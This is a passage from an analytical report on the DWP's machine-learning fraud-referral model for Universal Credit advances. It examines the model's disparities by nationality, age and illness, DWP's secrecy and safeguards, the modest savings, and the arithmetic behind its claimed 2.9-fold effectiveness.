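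DWP is right only in the narrow sense that nationality is not listed separately among the nine protected characteristics. These figures also cannot be used to measure ethnicity, since many people from ethnic minorities are UK nationals. But the model's referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is a disparity in a characteristic that the law protects. That alone does not make it unlawful, because the Act allows a practice that puts a group at a disadvantage if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so any dispute would be about whether the model is proportionate.

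The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model after hearing concerns about discrimination by nationality. It visited DWP and saw information that it could not publish. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), this assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA closed the case in August 2026 without further action.

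This is useful evidence that the model does not take nationality as an input. It doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, because a model can produce such a disparity from other characteristics correlated with nationality. The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects, who are from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. That could be true even if non-UK nationals as a whole are worse off, but DWP has published no separate figures for the citizens the IMA protects.

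### The analysis of February 2024 and what followed

DWP had carried out an earlier fairness analysis in February 2024, and later released a redacted version to the Public Law Project under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the 11-page document showed statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP nevertheless saw no "immediate concerns" of discrimination. It used the same phrase in its annual report that July, probably to summarise this analysis. MPs who read only the annual report would not have known that every comparison had shown a disparity.

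According to Computer Weekly, the 2024 document labelled age, nationality, reported illness and being in a couple as "protected characteristics". In 2025 DWP kept that label only for age, and explained that being in a couple is not the same as being married and that a reported illness may not amount to a disability in law. Those two distinctions are reasonable, but removing the label from nationality is not.

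DWP redacted the details that would have shown which age groups and nationalities the model selected more often. Without these details, some critics assumed which groups were disadvantaged. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, write that the analysis found bias "against" all four characteristics, and the Public Law Project had already said that the system discriminated against people with disabilities. The later figures do not support such a simple reading, because in 2024-25 the model referred couples and people who reported an illness less often than others.

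The 2024-25 figures don't fit DWP's expectations either. In its 2024 analysis, DWP expected disparities for people aged 25 and over and for disabled people because both groups tend to receive higher payments, which implies that the model would refer them more often. But in 2024-25 the model referred people aged 16 to 24 about one and a half times as often as those aged 25 to 34, and people who reported an illness about a third as often as those who did not. Either the pattern changed after the 2024 analysis or DWP's explanation was wrong.

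DWP said in 2024 that it had no immediate concerns about race, sex and the other characteristics it had not tested, because its safeguards apply to everyone. This argument is weak because a human review that begins after the referral cannot correct an imbalance in whom the model refers.

DWP also planned to repeat the analysis every quarter and decide each time whether to keep using the model. In March 2025 a minister told MPs that the department would publish its fairness assessments alongside its annual report and accounts, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 8*. The 2025-26 accounts came out in July 2026, but by early December DWP did not appear to have published another fairness assessment since the one from July 2025.

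The closest thing to a successor is the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published on 3 September, which concerns an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. The model could become more effective without becoming fairer, since retraining could make referrals more accurate overall while leaving the gap between age groups as wide as before. To show that retraining has helped the people the model over-referred, DWP would need to publish both ratios again for the retrained model, preferably with the share of referrals that staff decline.

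## The dispute over disclosure, safeguards and savings

Campaigners and DWP disagree about how much the department should publish, whether its safeguards protect honest claimants, and whether the model saves enough to be worth keeping. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, supports the campaigners on publication. Trendall reports him saying that the case shows departments must be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning if they want the public to trust it.

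### What DWP keeps secret

Data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that could seriously affect people. DWP wrote such an assessment for the advances model. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reports that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has a heavily redacted copy of the assessment on its website.

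In that copy, the Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges a risk that its training data contains "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes", which could harm claimants. Officials listed this in a risk register, with extensive testing as the remedy, so the entry shows that they thought the data could be biased, not that it was. The department's data protection officer advised it to choose the training data carefully and keep testing the model's outputs for bias, because the outcome could delay an advance or lead to a refusal.

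DWP also planned to keep training data for only 14 months. That would remove old biases from the data fairly quickly, but later versions of the model might then learn mostly from requests that earlier versions had selected.

Officials recorded a further risk that claimants would not know DWP had used AI to profile them. The department responded by mentioning AI in its general privacy policy, without details. It did not consult claimants, arguing that describing any specific measure would help fraudsters. The Public Law Project wants public bodies to tell people when an automated tool contributes to a decision about them, so that they can use their legal rights. DWP's staff cannot currently do this, because they do not know which requests the model referred. But the department could send a notice automatically after the decision, so that staff would not learn of the referral before deciding.

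Big Brother Watch's July 2025 report, *Suspicion by Design*, accuses DWP of becoming more secretive. The group gives examples of information that the department once disclosed and now withholds. Withholding this information does little to stop fraud, because it is already public. The group also says that officials treated even the programming languages as too sensitive to publish.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also withheld 17 fields from its December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, citing the freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The missing details include the system's architecture, the training data and how DWP cleaned it, how often the department uses the model, and its data-sharing agreements.

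DWP's case for withholding information is strongest for the characteristics that the model uses and the score that triggers a referral. A fraudster who knew them could adjust a false claim until it passed. The case is much weaker for some other fields, such as the model's version number, which seems of little use to a fraudster. DWP also withheld the scale of the model's use, although it gives the number of advances in the same record and Big Brother Watch had already published roughly how many requests the model scores.

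Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, told PublicTechnology that departments risk "marking their own homework" when they withhold fields from the register. The register has no appeal route, and departments are required to use it by government guidance rather than legislation. A campaigner can partly get around this by requesting each missing field under freedom of information law and, if DWP refuses, complaining to the ICO and then going to a tribunal, but that is slow. Selman suggests a more practical approach, in which departments work out what they can publish while they are still developing a tool.

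The need to keep information from fraudsters does not explain all of DWP's omissions. In a 2025 written answer on Parallel Parliament, the department objected to the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool" but named the advances model and pointed to the fairness figures. Lilian Greenwood's answer of October 2026 mentioned neither, although both were already public and repeating them could not have helped a fraudster.

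### Whether the safeguards protect honest claimants

DWP argues that honest claimants lose little when the model refers them, because a person makes the decision and the median delay is one day, the same as for requests caught by its other fraud controls.

The Department for Work and Pensions also argues that the alternative, demanding evidence from everyone before paying an advance, would burden far more honest people. This is its best argument, because the model refers few requests for checking. It refers at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, the largest age group, so even with higher rates for other ages, the overall figure must be below 4%.

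Critics answer that the remaining few per cent do not represent claimants as a whole, and that claimants must start finding extra evidence when the model selects a request, before any human has decided anything. A careful reviewer can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the claimant will still have lost time and worried. Both sides are right, because the model can reduce the total burden on honest claimants while concentrating what is left of it on older people and foreign nationals.

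The one-day figure may also leave out the people who suffered most. It is a median, so almost half of these claimants could have waited longer, and DWP does not publish how long the slowest cases took. It covers only requests that staff approved, so it excludes claimants who gave up or were refused because they could not find a document. People ask for advances because they cannot wait for their first payment, so the delay for the slowest tenth of cases would be a better test of the safeguard than the median.

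Appeals don't solve this problem. DWP says in its transparency record that claimants can appeal against payment decisions as usual, with no separate process for the model. But a claimant who was paid late has no refusal to appeal against, and claimants can't challenge a referral they don't know about.

Amnesty International, which called the system "untestable for discrimination", also accused DWP of claiming that the gaps in its data release it from its legal duty to treat people equally. This accusation goes too far, because DWP does not make that claim in its fairness assessment. It says there that it had due regard to its equality duty and that its safeguards protect everyone, whatever their characteristics.

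The most favourable outside assessment came from the citizens' rights watchdog, the IMA, which concluded that DWP had effective safeguards and that the model does not use nationality. But other inputs can stand in for nationality. Suppose the model used whether a claimant's bank account was new, and half of non-UK nationals but only a tenth of UK nationals had new accounts. If the model referred 6% of people with new accounts and 1% of everyone else, it would refer 3.5% of non-UK nationals and 1.5% of UK nationals. The ratio between those rates would be 2.3, about the same as the 2.27 that DWP measured. Leaving nationality out of the inputs is therefore a weak safeguard unless DWP also checks how the remaining inputs affect referrals.

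The IMA drew partly on the NAO's report on DWP's accounts and on an ICO report that it does not name. The NAO took its description of the safeguards mostly from DWP's own documents, so the description adds less independent support than it seems to. The IMA does not mention the NAO's more critical study of October 2025. The best reason to trust the IMA's decision is that DWP showed it classified information.

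### What the model saves

The model saved £4.4 million over three years by the NAO's estimate, and "less than £5.0m" over the same length of time according to Schofield. These figures come to about £1.5 million a year, or roughly £630 to £710 for each of the 7,000 or so requests that staff declined. The requests declined in a year equal less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances that DWP makes. All of DWP's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* (2025). That is about a thousand times as much as the model saved.

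The saving per request is close to the size of an average advance, which suggests that DWP counts little more than the advance it did not pay. This may understate the benefit, because stopping a fraudulent advance can also expose a false claim that would have drawn monthly payments, and the check may deter other fraudsters. But the figure could also be too high. It may include honest people refused for lacking a document and people who later reapplied successfully. Advances are also loans, so DWP would have recovered some of the money anyway.

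Selman said that such a small saving "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". When PublicTechnology asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost, DWP did not say.

At a committee hearing in December 2025, Schofield told MPs that anti-fraud measures should return £3 for every £1 spent, according to the UK Parliament transcript. To meet that standard, the model would need to have cost less than about £1.5 million over three years, including development and the time staff spent reviewing its referrals. The reviews alone could use up much of this. If staff declined one referral in ten, they had to review 70,000 requests to decline 7,000, which leaves about £21 per referral for all costs, including development. By contrast, Schofield expected Targeted Case Reviews to cost £300 million to £400 million a year and save £3 billion to £4 billion, a return of about ten to one.

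DWP's main reply is that the model is only one of its controls. Schofield wrote that improvements to the controls as a whole had prevented "a considerably larger volume and value" of fraudulent advances. This is plausible, because suspected fraud fell steeply in late 2019, after DWP introduced compulsory interviews and long before it had the model. But he gave no figure for advances. At the hearing he cited an estimate that DWP had prevented or detected £25 billion of fraud and error in a year, but this estimate is experimental, covers the whole benefit system and includes routine eligibility checks. Savings from other controls also don't justify the model and, if anything, suggest that DWP could manage without it.

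DWP's estimates of the remaining fraud do not settle the matter either. The department put advances fraud at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22, and fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap, so the true figure could have been £40 million in both years, or could have risen. DWP infers the level of advances fraud from its wider fraud statistics.

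The department nevertheless says that the model "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem". The midpoints of the two ranges fell by only 43%. The fall is more than half if measured from the NAO's 2020 report, in which suspected fraud was equivalent to about £65 million to £98 million a year. But that report used a narrower definition of fraud and counted suspected cases. Any fall before April 2022 also came before DWP used the model to hold back payments.

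Big Brother Watch wants DWP to pause any model that has unexplained disparities. By the department's figures, pausing the advances model would cost about £120,000 to £140,000 a month in lost savings, which is low enough to make the demand reasonable. Fraudsters might find out about the pause and take advantage, as they did when DWP opened online applications. But the department's other controls would still be running, and it could continue to send randomly chosen requests to staff.

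### The comparison with a control sample

DWP's main evidence that the model works is that it is 2.9 times more effective than a control sample at finding fraudulent requests. In the annex to its fairness assessment, DWP explains that the control sample combines randomly selected low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP compares the share of fraud in this sample with the share among the requests that the model rates high risk.

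If the mixture is simply half high-risk and half low-risk, the result cannot be 2.9. Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that staff find to be fraudulent, and *l* the share of low-risk requests. The ratio is then:

*h* ÷ ((*h* + *l*) ÷ 2) = 2*h* ÷ (*h* + *l*)

Even if the low-risk requests contained no fraud, this figure would be only 2. DWP may have weighted the sample to reflect how rare high-risk requests are, or "equal proportions" may mean that it took the same percentage of each group, such as 1%. Either method would compare the model fairly with choosing requests at random, but DWP does not say which it used.

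If the comparison is fair, the model catches less than 12% of the fraud that staff would find if they reviewed every request. The model refers fewer than 4% of requests. A random selection of that size would contain about the same percentage of the fraud, and the model's referrals contain 2.9 times as much.

DWP has not published the share of referrals that staff decline, but the 2.9 figure also gives a rough upper limit for it. The department's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances, £60 million, is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid out. If about the same share of requests is fraudulent, staff would decline at most 22% of the model's referrals. They would then approve at least 8,000 referred requests a year, compared with the 2,300 they decline. The true figures could differ because staff may refuse requests for reasons other than fraud.

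The model is still better than random checks. With random checks, staff would have to review about three times as many requests to find the same amount of fraud, and most of the extra requests would be honest. But a threefold improvement over chance is modest for a model that selects only the riskiest few per cent.

DWP itself accepted in July 2025 that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would give details of the promised retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. Schofield's July 2026 letter to the Public Accounts Committee was about that assessment.
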